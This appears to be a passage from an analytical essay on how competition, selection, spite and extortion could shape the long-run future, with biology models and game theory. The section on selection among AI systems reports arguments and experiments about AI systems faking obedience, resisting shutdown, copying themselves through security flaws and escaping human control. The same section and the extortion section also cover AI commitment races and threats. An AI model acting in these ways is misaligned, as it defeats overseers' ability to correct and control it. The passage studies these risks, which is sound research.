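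Christiano concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to the truth to be a good guide. He lists eleven ways it could fail. One is that people care about many things besides the distant future. If the AIs spend everything on gaining long-run influence while humans spend a tenth of their resources on it, the AIs' share rises from 1% to about 9%. Another is that a simple ideology may spread more easily by persuasion than a subtle one. Agents that don't mind destroying the world can also take profitable risks that others avoid, or make threats that others can't match. Christiano doubts that recklessness matters much, because he thinks wiping out humanity on purpose would be far easier than doing it by accident. He has no strong view about the threats.

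Some of these failures would help malicious agents, but only those that also had the relevant trait. Sadists who wanted to torment people for as long as possible would lose as much as anyone else if the world ended, so being reckless about that risk would work against their goal. They might well have fewer scruples than other people, which would help them where scruples can be a disadvantage in competition.

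### When good values are a handicap

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith returned to the strategy-stealing assumption in 2025. He argued that even if engineers could get AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend, the content of some good values could still put those who hold them at a competitive disadvantage.

His main example is "locust-like" values, his term for wanting only to consume resources and expand as fast as possible. If burning up an entire galaxy let an agent reach the next one 1% faster, an agent with these values would do it, because it has no other use for the galaxy. Agents that wanted the galaxy for happy people or for paperclips would not. They could match the locust's speed only by destroying the resources they hoped to use.

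This is different from a race that everyone would like to stop. Two countries that build up their arsenals out of fear of each other would both rather have small arsenals and spend the savings on something else. Groups racing to settle the galaxy might waste much of it in their hurry, even though they would all prefer to go slowly. In these cases, all sides gain from an agreement, provided each can trust the others to keep it. A locust has no reason to agree, because it likes the race and is happy to build weapons. Someone who wants an enemy destroyed whatever the consequences would likewise see little point in a peace treaty. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that better technology will help agents escape the races nobody wants. He thinks the best futures would also require limits on locust-like competitors, which would be dangerous because somebody would need the power to enforce them.

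How much locusts could take depends on whether attack or defence is easier in space, which nobody knows. If galaxies are easy to defend, locusts would keep only the places they reached first. Carlsmith admits that the example is somewhat contrived, since he could pick whatever values would do best against good ones. Real competition might never produce locusts. But he sees a gradual pressure in that direction, because an agent that starts to value growth for its own sake may outgrow one that values it only as a means.

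Carlsmith thinks a world ruled by locusts might not be as empty as people imagine, because locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and solve new problems, and intelligent minds might be conscious. Such a world could contain a great deal of suffering, or a mixture of good and bad like that in nature. The suffering would be a by-product, because locusts do not want anyone to suffer. Carlsmith notes separately that sadists are not necessarily good competitors.

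Moral constraints are a more familiar handicap. An agent that refuses to lie, cheat or steal has fewer options than one that will do all three when it benefits from them. Honest agents may find it easier to attract partners, so the refusal isn't always a disadvantage. But it sometimes will be, and competitors with no such rules can behave honestly whenever that benefits them.

The most worrying case is one where the most competitive methods themselves involve suffering. Suppose the fastest way to train digital workers is to hurt them when they fail. A group that refuses, and therefore grows 2 percentage points more slowly, will shrink relative to its rivals exactly as fast as the impatient sadists in the earlier example. If it instead adopts the method for now and promises to be kind later, it keeps its share of the future but becomes responsible for the suffering in the meantime. Patience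 therefore doesn't help people who object to the methods themselves. Sadists would not face this choice, because they don't object to the methods and might even enjoy them.

It is unclear whether cruel methods are more competitive. Over the past century or so, free societies have done well against dictatorships, which suggests that treating people decently can be a strength. Carlsmith warns that this is a short record for judging every political system that might ever exist. It also comes from a time when economies depended on human workers, who, unlike digital servants built never to complain, can withhold their effort.

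### Futures that nobody chooses

Competition can also push the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls this outcome an evolutionary future. His main historical example is the rise of farming. Farmers got more food from a piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and suffered more disease than the people they replaced.

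Many countries survive despite keeping laws and customs that put them at some economic disadvantage, but Assadi gives two reasons why this may not last. First, people in rich countries live far above subsistence, but if economic growth eventually reaches a limit and populations keep growing, most people could become poor again and have little to spare for anything except survival. Second, technology has been changing too fast for competition to weed out inefficient practices. Once it stopped changing, the most competitive practices would have time to displace the others.

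Digital minds could speed up the process, since their owners could copy the best workers and alter them. Assadi suggests that competition might give such minds greater concentration, more joy in their work or more fear of doing it badly. Joy and fear would have very different moral consequences, but competition would favour whichever produced better work. If fear worked better, the economy might fill up with frightened minds although nobody wanted this. Competition might also eliminate consciousness if it proved useless, leaving neither joy nor suffering. In space, settlers who spent resources on anything except making more settlers might gradually lose out to those who did not.

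Assadi thinks that a world government, very strong cooperation between states or a lasting advantage for defenders could each prevent an evolutionary future. If that future is inevitable without at least one of them, it is at least as likely as all three being missing. Suppose someone gives a world government a 50% chance, cooperation a 50% chance if there is no world government, and a defensive advantage a 50% chance if there is neither. They should then put the probability of an evolutionary future at one in eight or more, assuming that humanity survives. Assadi doesn't defend particular numbers, and leaves open how good or bad this future would be. His cases give little reason to expect more agents who want harm, and more reason to expect suffering that nobody can stop.

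### Selection among AI systems

Some researchers think that this kind of selection will soon act on AI, or already does. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some types spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions, because developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that succeed. New versions can appear within hours or days, so selection could change AI systems far faster than it changes animals.

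Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish AI, meaning systems that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Suppose one company instructs its AI agents never to break the law, while another tells them only not to get caught. The second company's agents can do everything the first company's can, and can also break the law when it is profitable. They bring in more money, so other companies copy the approach. Systems that are hard to switch off, or that make themselves indispensable to their users, should also last longer than others.

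Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that this argument leaves out who is doing the selecting. Selection in the wild often produces selfish animals, but breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from breeding. Both processes meet Hendrycks's conditions. AI systems currently resemble the dogs, because people decide which ones to copy or discard, and customers generally want obedient products. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be gravely dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision.

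A clever AI could pretend to be obedient so that its developers kept it. Boudry and Friederich reply that only an AI that was already selfish would have a reason to pretend, so pretence can't explain where the selfishness came from. This answers Hendrycks's argument about selection, but AI systems could still acquire bad aims some other way. Boudry and Friederich also stress that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army might select the AI systems that were best at killing.

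In *Evolvable AI*, published in *PNAS* in 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. They doubt that the comparison with farm animals is reassuring. Farmers select cows for their milk, which doesn't make the cows harder to control, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, which might make them harder to control. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, responds that chess computers have become far better than any human without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak, because a chess program knows nothing about its own situation, and Boudry and Friederich themselves expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems that do.

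Müller and colleagues also point out that AI companies are not the only ones who can breed AI systems. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published it, and some people will select for addictiveness, the ability to get past filters or skill at attacking computers. Boudry accepts this but does not call it blind evolution, since the harm still comes from what people want. He is right about the cause, but this is little reassurance to anyone worried about harmful agents, because if malicious people can breed AI systems, harmful ones can exist without competition favouring harm.

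The two sides disagree most about how close AI is to escaping human control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they exploited security flaws to copy themselves without permission. They acknowledge that evolution did not cause this behaviour, but argue that the behaviour could allow evolution to begin. They add that developers can test only how a system behaves, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that dog breeders also selected for behaviour for thousands of years without understanding what produced it.

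If self-copying AI escaped, it could be difficult to remove. Müller and colleagues expect imperfect attempts to stamp out evolving AI to favour systems that are good at evading them, just as antibiotics kill the most vulnerable bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Boudry agrees, but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and security software, in which neither side wins permanently. Both he and his opponents support a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

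None of these researchers argues that selection would make AI systems want to hurt people for its own sake. In Hendrycks's account, AI systems take over people's jobs, deceive people and gain power over them because this helps the systems spread, so the harm would be instrumental or a by-product.

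## When selection rewards harming rivals

Selection can also favour harm more directly. When success depends on outdoing competitors, an organism can gain by harming them, even if it also harms itself. In 1970 the evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton asked whether evolution could ever produce an animal that hurt itself to hurt another animal more, which biologists call spite.

### Negative relatedness

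Hamilton had already explained why animals sometimes help others at a cost to themselves. Gardner (2004), in *Developments in the theory of social evolution*, gives the rule as

*RB* > *C*

Here *C* is how much reproductive success the actor loses, *B* is how much the recipient gains, and *R* is how closely the two are related. A gene that makes an animal help its sisters can spread because the sisters often carry the same gene. A spiteful act has a negative *B*, so the rule can hold only if *R* is negative too.

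Relatedness can be negative in Hamilton's rule because it is measured relative to the rest of the population. Many people think of it instead as the probability that two animals inherited the same gene from an ancestor, which can't be below zero. In Hamilton's rule, the actor's relatedness to itself is 1 and its relatedness to an average member of the population is 0, so anyone less likely than average to carry the actor's genes has negative relatedness. Suppose 40% of a population carries some gene, and a carrier meets a stranger with a 10% chance of having it. The stranger's relatedness at that gene is (0.1 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or −0.5. If the carrier gives up 1 unit of fitness to reduce the stranger's by 3, then *RB* is (−0.5) × (−3), or 1.5, which is more than the *C* of 1. The gene spreads because the offspring that the stranger fails to have would mostly have lacked it, and the offspring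 that take their place are more likely to carry it.

An actor's relatedness to the average stranger is slightly negative even if it cannot tell one stranger from another. In a population of *N*, the actor makes up 1/*N* of the total. Relatedness must average zero over everyone, including the actor, so its relatedness to the others must be −1/(*N* − 1). This is −1 in a population of two, but only −0.01 in a population of 101. Hamilton concluded that spite could matter only in tiny populations on their way to extinction, and called it the "final infection that kills failing twigs of the evolutionary tree".

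### Counting the rivals

The same result follows from comparing a competitor with its rivals, without any mention of genes. Suppose *N* shopkeepers compete in a town, and one of them does something that costs the shopkeeper *c* and costs one rival *d*. Spread over all *N* − 1 rivals, the average loss is *d*/(*N* − 1). The shopkeeper therefore gains on the average rival only if

*d* > *c*(*N* − 1)

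Hamilton's rule gives the same condition if we set *B* to −*d*, *C* to *c* and *R* to −1/(*N* − 1). With two shops, a shopkeeper who spends £1,000 to cost the other £5,000 gains £4,000 on that rival. With eleven shops, the same attack costs the average rival only £500, so the attacker loses £500 relative to that average. To come out ahead, the attacker would have to cost the victim more than £10,000, because the nine other shops also gain on the victim without spending anything.

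The number of rivals stops mattering if a single act hurts all of them. If every rival loses *d*, the average loss is *d*, and the condition is just *d* > *c*. A shopkeeper who pays £1,000 to cause a shortage that costs each of ten competitors £1,500 gains £500 relative to each of them and does £15,000 of damage. With a hundred competitors, the same act would give him the same advantage and do £150,000 of damage. Large numbers therefore protect against attacks on individuals much better than against attacks on something that everyone depends on.

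Biologists originally studied contests like these using the concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that, once common, does better than any rare alternative. The usual version assumes an infinite population, where one individual cannot noticeably change how well the others do on average. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended the concept to finite populations and to contests with any number of players. In a small population, an individual can improve its standing either by doing better or by making the rest do worse.

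Birds that defend more land than they need might be an example. In 1977 the biologist Jared Verner suggested that oversized territories could spread because they keep competitors away from scarce resources. Others doubted that such indiscriminate spite could last. Knowlton and Parker (1979), in *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite*, showed mathematically that it can be evolutionarily stable, but that large populations will have little of it. This agrees with the arithmetic above, since the total harm one bird does by withholding land is limited, however many rivals share that harm.

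### Local and global competition

An animal may compete with only a small fraction of its species. Gardner and Stuart West argued in 2004 that Hamilton was right about tiny populations, but that the relevant population is the individuals competing for the same resources. Twenty larvae inside one fruit may be a tiny population in this sense, even if their species has billions of members.

Altruism can spread when groups compete with one another, while spite can spread when most competition is within the group. Altruists do worse than the selfish members of their own group, but a group with many altruists may produce more offspring than other groups. Spiteful individuals do better than the rest of their group, but the group as a whole produces fewer offspring.

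Let *a* be the fraction of an individual's competitors that belong to its own group of *N*, with the rest coming from a much larger population. Suppose again that one group member loses *c* of its own success to reduce another member's by *d*, and that such behaviour is rare elsewhere. The group's average success falls by (*c* + *d*)/*N*, while the wider population's stays the same. The actor does better than its average competitor only if *d* > *c*(*N*/*a* − 1). The table shows how many times larger the victim's loss must be than the actor's.

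| Group size | All competition local | Half local | One tenth local |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 19 |
| 11 | 10 | 21 | 109 |
| 101 | 100 | 201 | 1,009 |

When all competition is global, selection does not favour spite, however much damage it does. A rare spiteful individual loses *c* and gains nothing, because almost none of its competitors are among the neighbours it has harmed.

### Contests between pairs

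The standard replicator equation has no room for spite of this kind, because it compares each type's payoff with the average for the whole population. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, changed the comparison. In their model, two individuals meet at random, and the one with the lower payoff may switch to the other's type, with a probability proportional to the gap between them. This gives

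*dxᵢ/dt* = *xᵢ* Σⱼ *xⱼ* (*aᵢⱼ* − *aⱼᵢ*)

where *xᵢ* is the share of type *i*, and *aᵢⱼ* is what type *i* gets when it meets type *j*. In words, a type spreads if it usually gets more than its opponents get from the same encounters, even if both get very little.

The Hawk–Dove game shows the difference this makes. Two animals meet over a prize worth 1. Two doves share it and get ½ each, while a hawk takes the whole prize from a dove. Two hawks fight and average −½ each. Under the standard equation, the population settles at half hawks and half doves, because beyond that point hawks do worse than doves. If 80% are hawks, for example, a hawk averages −0.2 and a dove 0.1. Under the modified equation, doves keep turning into hawks, because a hawk always gets more than the dove it meets. Eventually every animal is a hawk and averages −½, although a population of doves would have averaged ½.

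Morgan and Steiglitz also mixed the two equations by replacing *aᵢⱼ* in the standard equation with *aᵢⱼ* − *αaⱼᵢ*, where *α* is between 0 and 1, so that a rival's loss counts *α* times as much as one's own gain. In simulations with 1,000 animals, a prize of 0.4 and a fighting cost of 0.6, the population settled at 667 hawks when *α* was 0, 815 when it was 0.1, and 1,000 when it was 0.2 or 0.4.

*How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (Karev, 2024) describes an equation by the mathematician Christian Hilbe for an infinite population whose members interact and reproduce in random groups of size *N*. When rearranged, it has the same equilibria as Morgan and Steiglitz's equation with *α* = 1/(*N* − 1). A rival's loss therefore counts as much as one's own gain in groups of two, but only a tenth as much in groups of eleven, as in the shopkeepers' case. In the simulated game, hawks would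 take over completely in groups of six or fewer.

Morgan and Steiglitz expect *α* to be small in nature, where survival rarely depends on a single opponent. One can also question whether their hawks are spiteful. A hawk that robs a dove is simply selfish. It loses out only when it meets other hawks, so it counts as spiteful only on average, once hawks are common.

These equations take the weight on rivals' losses as given and don't explain why an animal would evolve to care about them. Karev let the weight itself evolve in several versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both would do better if neither did. Selection eliminated spite in one version and pushed it to the maximum in another. The results seem to differ because universal defection gives each player 1 in the first version and −2 in the second. Karev counts the credit for rivals'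 losses as part of the payoff that drives population growth, so when everyone is losing, the most spiteful population appears to do best. Adding 3 to every payoff in the second version would reverse the result without changing the gaps between players, so the model is poor evidence that selection favours a concern with rank in general.

### Bacteria that poison their neighbours

Nearly all bacteria make bacteriocins, toxins that mostly kill other members of the same species. A cell that makes them grows more slowly and in some species has to burst to release them. Its close relatives are immune to the toxins. Bacteriocins are probably the best-studied example of biological spite, and researchers can watch them evolve in a test tube.

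In *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, Inglis, Roberts and colleagues (2011) took a bacterium that infects humans and pitted a strain that makes a toxin against a strain that the toxin kills. The toxin producer grew more slowly than its victim when each was alone. When the two shared a tube, the producer did much better than its victim if it started with at least 1% of the cells, but at 0.1% it killed too few competitors to make up for its slower growth. A mutant of the producer that lacked the toxin had no such advantage, so the toxin was responsible.

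The main experiment independently varied two conditions that usually go together in nature, the mixing of strains within tubes and the scale of competition. Each population occupied six tubes, with equal numbers of producers and victims overall. In some populations every tube contained both strains, while in others each tube contained only one. For global competition, the researchers pooled all six tubes before picking the colonies that would start the next round, so more productive tubes contributed more. For local competition, every tube contributed equally. Each treatment had six copies and ran for five rounds.

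Toxin producers did best where the strains shared tubes and competition was local. Sharing tubes mattered much more than the scale of competition, and producers in mixed tubes became more common even when competition was global. When the strains lived apart, the victims took over every population under global competition, because they grew faster and were never exposed to the toxin. Under local competition, neither strain became more common, as expected when every tube contributes equally.

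The rule that selection never favours spite under global competition assumes that spiteful individuals are rare. Inglis and colleagues show that once toxin producers are common throughout the population, killing a victim makes room for other producers, wherever they live. If making the toxin slows growth by 1% and the toxin slows its victims' growth by 10%, producers can spread under global competition once they exceed about 10% of the population. The scale of competition may therefore matter more for whether spite can get started than for whether it can persist.

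Toxin producers also compete with cells that are immune to the toxin but don't make it, which easily arise from producers by mutation. *Toxin production spontaneously becomes regulated by local cell density* describes modelling work in which these cells displace the producers in a shaken flask, because they benefit fully from the poisoning without the burden of making the toxin. This is a version of the shopkeepers' problem, in which bystanders gain from an attack without contributing to it. On a surface, where cells interact only with their neighbours, producers and victims can coexist.

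More spite among bacteria does not necessarily mean more harm overall. *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review of research on how parasites evolve, describes two studies in which hosts infected with several toxin-producing strains died less often than hosts infected with one, presumably because the strains killed each other and so multiplied more slowly.

### Wasps that kill their brothers

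*Copidosoma floridanum* is a parasitic wasp that usually lays one male and one female egg inside a moth egg. Each wasp egg divides into between 1,000 and 2,000 genetically identical larvae, which later eat the moth caterpillar from the inside. Most grow into adults, but some become soldiers, which die inside the host without reproducing. Female soldiers attack parasites of other species and kill most of their brothers.

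Gardner thinks this may be an overlooked example of spite, because the soldier gives up any chance of reproducing and its brother dies. Competition is intensely local, since the larvae compete for the food in a single caterpillar. A soldier is less closely related to its brothers than to its sisters, which are its clones. Its relatedness to its brothers is therefore negative when measured against its average relatedness to the larvae in the caterpillar.

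Other biologists deny that the brothers lose anything in evolutionary terms. Otsuki, Uka and colleagues point out in *Mass killing by female soldier larvae is adaptive for the killed male* (2019) that the wasps mate on the dead caterpillar as soon as they emerge, and that a few males can fertilise all the females. A dead male leaves food for another female, who will probably mate with one of his surviving clones, so his genes may do better if he dies. They estimate that killing 94–98% of the males is best for both sexes. In their model, a brood of 2,000 wasps should contain roughly 40 to 120 males, which matches what they found in Japan.

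The match is less impressive than it looks, because the prediction depends on how many females one male can fertilise, and the researchers assumed a range of values for this instead of measuring it. They also assumed that mating away from the caterpillar is negligible. If males often found mates elsewhere, they would lose more by being killed, and the sexes would be in real conflict. Male larvae try to hide in the caterpillar's fat, which is compatible with a conflict but may just ensure that a few of them survive.

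A more direct test went against the spite explanation, which predicts that soldiers should attack distant relatives more readily than close ones. In *Higher aggression towards closer relatives by soldier larvae in a polyembryonic wasp*, Dunn, Dunn and colleagues (2014) placed single soldiers next to clumps of developing larvae of the opposite sex and recorded whether the soldier bit them within an hour. Half of the 244 encounters involved closer relatives and half more distant ones. Female soldiers attacked more often than males, as expected, but both sexes were more aggressive towards the closer relatives. An earlier study had found the reverse. Dunn and colleagues had to use large soldiers that emerge late and may specialise in fighting other species, so their result doesn't settle the matter, but it makes the wasps a much less secure example of spite than the bacteria.

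### Spite, self-interest or help to relatives

Similar doubts apply to most supposed cases of spite in nature. In 1982 the anthropologist Robert Boyd objected that an animal which hurts its competitors usually benefits from the weaker competition that follows, so the behaviour is selfish. The biologist E. O. Wilson had suggested that spite could spread by benefiting the actor's relatives, even without negative relatedness. Wilson's idea fits bacteria fairly well. The cell that bursts dies, but *Antagonistic interactions peak at intermediate genetic distance in clinical and laboratory strains* notes that its immune clones benefit. The idea also fits honeybees and other social insects whose workers eat one another's eggs, since this leaves more food for the queen's sons, to whom the workers are more closely related.

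Gardner replies to Boyd that negative relatedness already includes the benefit of weaker competition, so calling that benefit selfish counts it twice. Wilson's idea can also overlap with Hamilton's. A worker that eats another worker's egg destroys a nephew and helps a brother, and where the nephew and brother would compete for the same food, the nephew is less related to the worker than the average competitor is. *How to distinguish altruism from spite* (2013) treats a population of fixed size as the hardest case for making that distinction, because any gain to one individual must be a loss to others.

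The dispute is partly about how to classify the behaviour, since both sides agree about which behaviour will spread. For the long-run future, it is more useful to ask whether selection would still favour harm if the actor could get the same advantage without hurting anyone. If the wasp soldiers' sisters had unlimited food, they would gain little from their brothers' deaths, and selection would no longer favour the killing, except perhaps to adjust the number of males. The harm in these examples works like instrumental harm, although no agent needs to intend it. Advantages based purely on rank are different, because giving everyone more food would not change who came first.

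### Refusing a deal at one's own expense

Spite can also mean refusing an offer that would benefit both sides. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split of a sum of money, and if the other refuses it, neither gets anything. Players who care only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people in experiments often reject offers below about 30% of the total. Researchers who model the game usually call a player spiteful if he offers little and demands a lot, because this makes many deals fail, at a cost to both sides.

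Zhang and Fu (2017), in *Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness*, simulated selfish, fair, altruistic and spiteful players in populations of limited size. Larger populations contained less spite and selfishness and more altruism. Spiteful players also helped fair ones to survive. Selfish players, who made low offers and accepted anything, exploited altruists and so gained an advantage over fair players. Spiteful players removed that advantage by refusing the low offers, which unintentionally punished the selfish players.

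*Prejudice driven spite*, by Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025), models a game in which spite can become more common as the population grows. Players offer and demand either 10% or 50%. Some are prejudiced, offering more to each other and demanding less, but treating everyone else worse. When prejudice changes offers and demands by less than 20 percentage points, spite is uncommon and becomes rarer as the population grows from 10 to 100. Above that threshold, spite jumps to about half the population when selection is strong, and it becomes more common as the population grows.

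The threshold is the point at which prejudice makes spiteful players accept each other's offers. Without prejudice, a spiteful player would offer 10% and demand 50%. If prejudice shifts these numbers by 15 points, two such players offer each other 25% and demand 35%, so they never make a deal. If it shifts them by 25 points, they offer 35% and demand 25%, so they always do. They can then prosper by dealing with each other while refusing to deal with outsiders. When Patra and colleagues gave players hostility to outsiders without favouritism towards their own kind, spite showed no such jump.

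This result is less alarming than the headline figure suggests. Half the population may count as spiteful by strategy, but they rarely meet an outsider they could harm, because almost everyone is prejudiced in large populations under strong selection. Above the threshold, the lowest offer that prejudiced players make to one another is higher than the highest share they demand, so every deal between them goes through. Spiteful players would be dangerous to a minority, or to a second large group they had just encountered. The model also leaves out rivalry between prejudiced groups, because every prejudiced player in it regards every other as one of their own.

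Refusals can benefit even people who were not trying to help anyone. *Stochastic ultimatum game* (Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty, 2026) models the owner of a renewable resource, such as a fishery, who repeatedly bargains with someone able to harvest it. Each deal uses up some of the resource, which has time to recover when a deal fails. Fair behaviour dominates when the resource grows back quickly, but spite dominates when it grows back slowly and has run low. The resulting refusals let the resource recover, and fair behaviour then spreads among players who meet repeatedly. This benefit depends on the assumption that refusing a deal stops the harvesting. There might be no such benefit if the owner could harvest alone, or if spiteful neighbours burned one another's boats and nets without letting the fish recover.

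### What carries over to the long-run future

These models don't describe civilisations, but their main lesson does not depend on genes. Attacking rivals is most likely to benefit the attacker when there are few rivals, they compete mainly with one another, and rewards depend on rank. A few great powers sharing a planet would meet all three conditions if each cared mainly about its strength relative to the others. In *Evolutionary determinants of war*, Konrad and Morath (2013) applied Schaffer's concept to small sets of players, such as neighbouring countries. They found that evolution favours preferences that lead players to reject some peaceful divisions of resources they would accept if they cared only about their own payoffs.

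The danger can grow as contestants are eliminated. With eleven contestants, selection favours an attack on one of them only if it harms the target more than ten times as much as it harms the attacker. With three left, it only has to do more than twice as much harm to the target as to the attacker. A prize for first place can have a similar effect even in a large field, because the leader may have only one serious challenger. People compete for rank in elections and promotions, and developers sometimes train AI systems by scoring them against one another.

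A large population with many independent competitors would make most private attacks unprofitable, as would rewards for absolute success. A trader who sells to customers across a continent gains little by burning down the shop next door. But large numbers don't protect against weapons that damage every rival at once, such as an engineered plague to which only the attacker is immune. The attacker would still need to lose less than its average rival, which is hard if rivals can retaliate, since retaliation adds to *c*.

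Expansion into empty territory could also favour peaceful groups over spiteful ones. Van Dyken, Müller and colleagues (2013), in *Spatial population expansion promotes the evolution of cooperation*, mixed two strains of yeast. Cooperators made an enzyme that breaks down sugar outside the cell, where their neighbours could eat it too, while defectors made none. In a shaken flask, the cooperators lost out to the defectors. On a plate where the colony could spread outwards, they first declined and then recovered, because mostly cooperative patches advanced faster than patches of defectors. Groups that settle space might likewise do better by growing quickly than by sabotaging their neighbours. Van Dyken and colleagues also warn that whichever type happens to be at the front can spread for that reason alone, and that in principle this could include a spiteful type. Once settlers had filled the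 available territory, growth would again come mostly at the expense of neighbours.

Even under the worst of these conditions, selection would favour only a limited kind of harm. In all these models, harming a competitor is an advantage because it reduces the competitor's success. Killing a competitor ends its success, so keeping it alive in pain instead would bring no extra advantage. Creating new victims would bring none either, and it would use up resources and might produce new rivals. Selection would work against an agent that kept tormenting its enemies after beating them, as it works against impatient sadists. Bacteria that release toxins and wasps that attack rivals with their jaws are therefore poor models for a civilisation that fills planets with torture.

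The models also describe only behaviour, not motives. As with the fighting dogs, attacks on rivals could come from fear or hunger. But selection could also produce a desire to see rivals lose, which might bring the further advantage of frightening others into giving way. That desire could outlast its usefulness, just as people still crave sugar when they have plenty to eat. If selection ever made powerful minds want to harm rivals for its own sake, they could go on wanting it after the competition was over, when no rival was left to take advantage of the resources they wasted on it.

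## Harm used as a threat

Competition alone gives an agent reasons to weaken or kill its rivals, but no reason to keep them alive in pain. Extortion can give it one, because torture may well be what a victim would pay most to prevent. If the victim refuses, even an extortionist who wanted only the money may carry out the torture. Researchers call this an executed threat.

### How a threat works

An extortionist has to find out what the victim most wants to avoid, commit to bringing it about, demand a concession, and carry out the threat if the victim refuses.

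An extortionist's choice of threat depends on the victim's values. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not, so she can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he hands over resources for projects he considers worthless. Caring about strangers or animals therefore makes a person easier to extort, and the harm can fall on those who aren't involved in the dispute. Alice could instead threaten to destroy something Bob values, or to stop producing it, but Forethought expects threats of specific harm to give her more leverage with the same resources.

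It is hard to commit to a threat, because carrying it out usually leaves the threatener worse off and gains nothing once the victim has refused. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies s-risks, explains that in standard game theory the victim expects a rational threatener to back down, and so refuses. A threatener who foresees this makes no threat. Perfectly rational agents who met only once and could not bind themselves would therefore never carry out a threat.

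Clifton gives three reasons why real agents might carry out a threat even after the victim refuses to give in. A threatener that will meet other victims can build a reputation for carrying out its threats. Some agents punish others at their own expense, as people do when they reject low offers in the ultimatum game. A threatener may also be able to remove its option of backing down, for example by building a machine that will do the harm automatically.

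Suppose a threatener demands 30 units of some resource, and carrying out the threat would cost it 5 and the victim 60.

| What happens | Threatener | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| The victim pays | +30 | −30 |
| The victim refuses and the threatener backs down | 0 | 0 |
| The victim refuses and the threatener does the harm | −5 | −60 |

A victim would give in if it knew the threatener was committed, since losing 30 is better than losing 60, and would refuse if it knew the threatener was bluffing. Usually the victim has to guess. If it thinks a fraction *p* of threateners are committed, it expects to lose 60*p* by refusing, so it should refuse whenever *p* is below one half.

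If 40% of threateners are committed, a victim who refuses loses 24 units on average, which is less than the payment of 30, so refusing is the right decision. But in 40% of cases the threatener does the harm and the two sides lose 65 units between them, which is the worst outcome in the table. Both would have preferred the payment. The harm happens even though neither side made a mistake or wanted anyone to suffer.

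### Why rational agents reach the last step

Clifton explains such failures using the work of the political scientist James Fearon, who asked in 1995 why rational states fight wars that leave both sides worse off. Fearon answered that states have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, that they cannot credibly commit to a peace settlement, and that some prizes cannot be divided.

Private information explains the losses in the example. A committed threatener can't prove its commitment by stating it, because bluffers make the same claim. Victims have private information too, and one who would lose 60 may pretend that it would lose only 20, hoping the threatener will give up. A threatener who has met many such victims may then disbelieve one who really would lose only 20, and commit itself to a demand for 30 that this victim is certain to refuse.

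AI systems might be able to avoid some of this by letting others inspect them. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study agents that can release private information conditionally, which could make honesty less risky. But *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that information failures are especially likely between humans and AI, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret.

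Incompatible commitments can cause disaster even when everyone knows what everyone else wants. The threatener should back down if the victim has already committed to never paying, but the victim should pay if the threatener has committed first. Each therefore has a reason to commit before the other, and if they do so at about the same time, the harm follows automatically. Clifton compares this to Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, but if both drivers do this at about the same time, they crash.

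In 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk gave the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either can check what the other has done. They could try to avoid a clash by promising to withdraw any demand that turned out incompatible with the other's. But an AI known to withdraw its demands would encourage its rival to ask for more, so each might prefer to be inflexible.

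Greater openness could make such threats less likely or more likely. Clifton notes that a country that watches its neighbour closely may discover a doomsday device before the neighbour can finish it. But openness could also encourage countries to bind themselves to carrying out a threat, since they have little reason to do so if the other side can't see it.

Prizes that cannot be divided are a weaker explanation. Suppose two countries each value a territory at 100, have an even chance of winning it in a war, and would each lose 20 by fighting. Each would gain 30 on average from war and 50 from drawing lots. Clifton discusses a version in which both sides trust a simulated war to pick the winner. Either method works only if the loser accepts the result, so the problem is again one of commitment.

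Better ways of making commitments would help agents avoid conflict, but they would also help extortionists. Clifton notes that enforceable contracts seem to have greatly increased trade, but the law typically won't let people arrange to be imprisoned if they fail to carry out a threat. Powerful AI systems might be able to bind themselves without relying on courts.

### Spite as a commitment device

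A threatener who wanted the harm would not need a machine to make it carry out the threat. Suppose it counts each unit the victim loses as *w* units gained. Carrying out the threat is then worth 60*w* − 5 to it, which is positive if *w* is more than 1/12. Even a mild preference for harm meets this condition, since an agent with *w* = 1/10 cares ten times as much about its own gains as about the victim's losses. Such an agent would much rather have the 30 units than do the harm, but it will do the harm willingly if the victim refuses, so a victim who knows this should pay.

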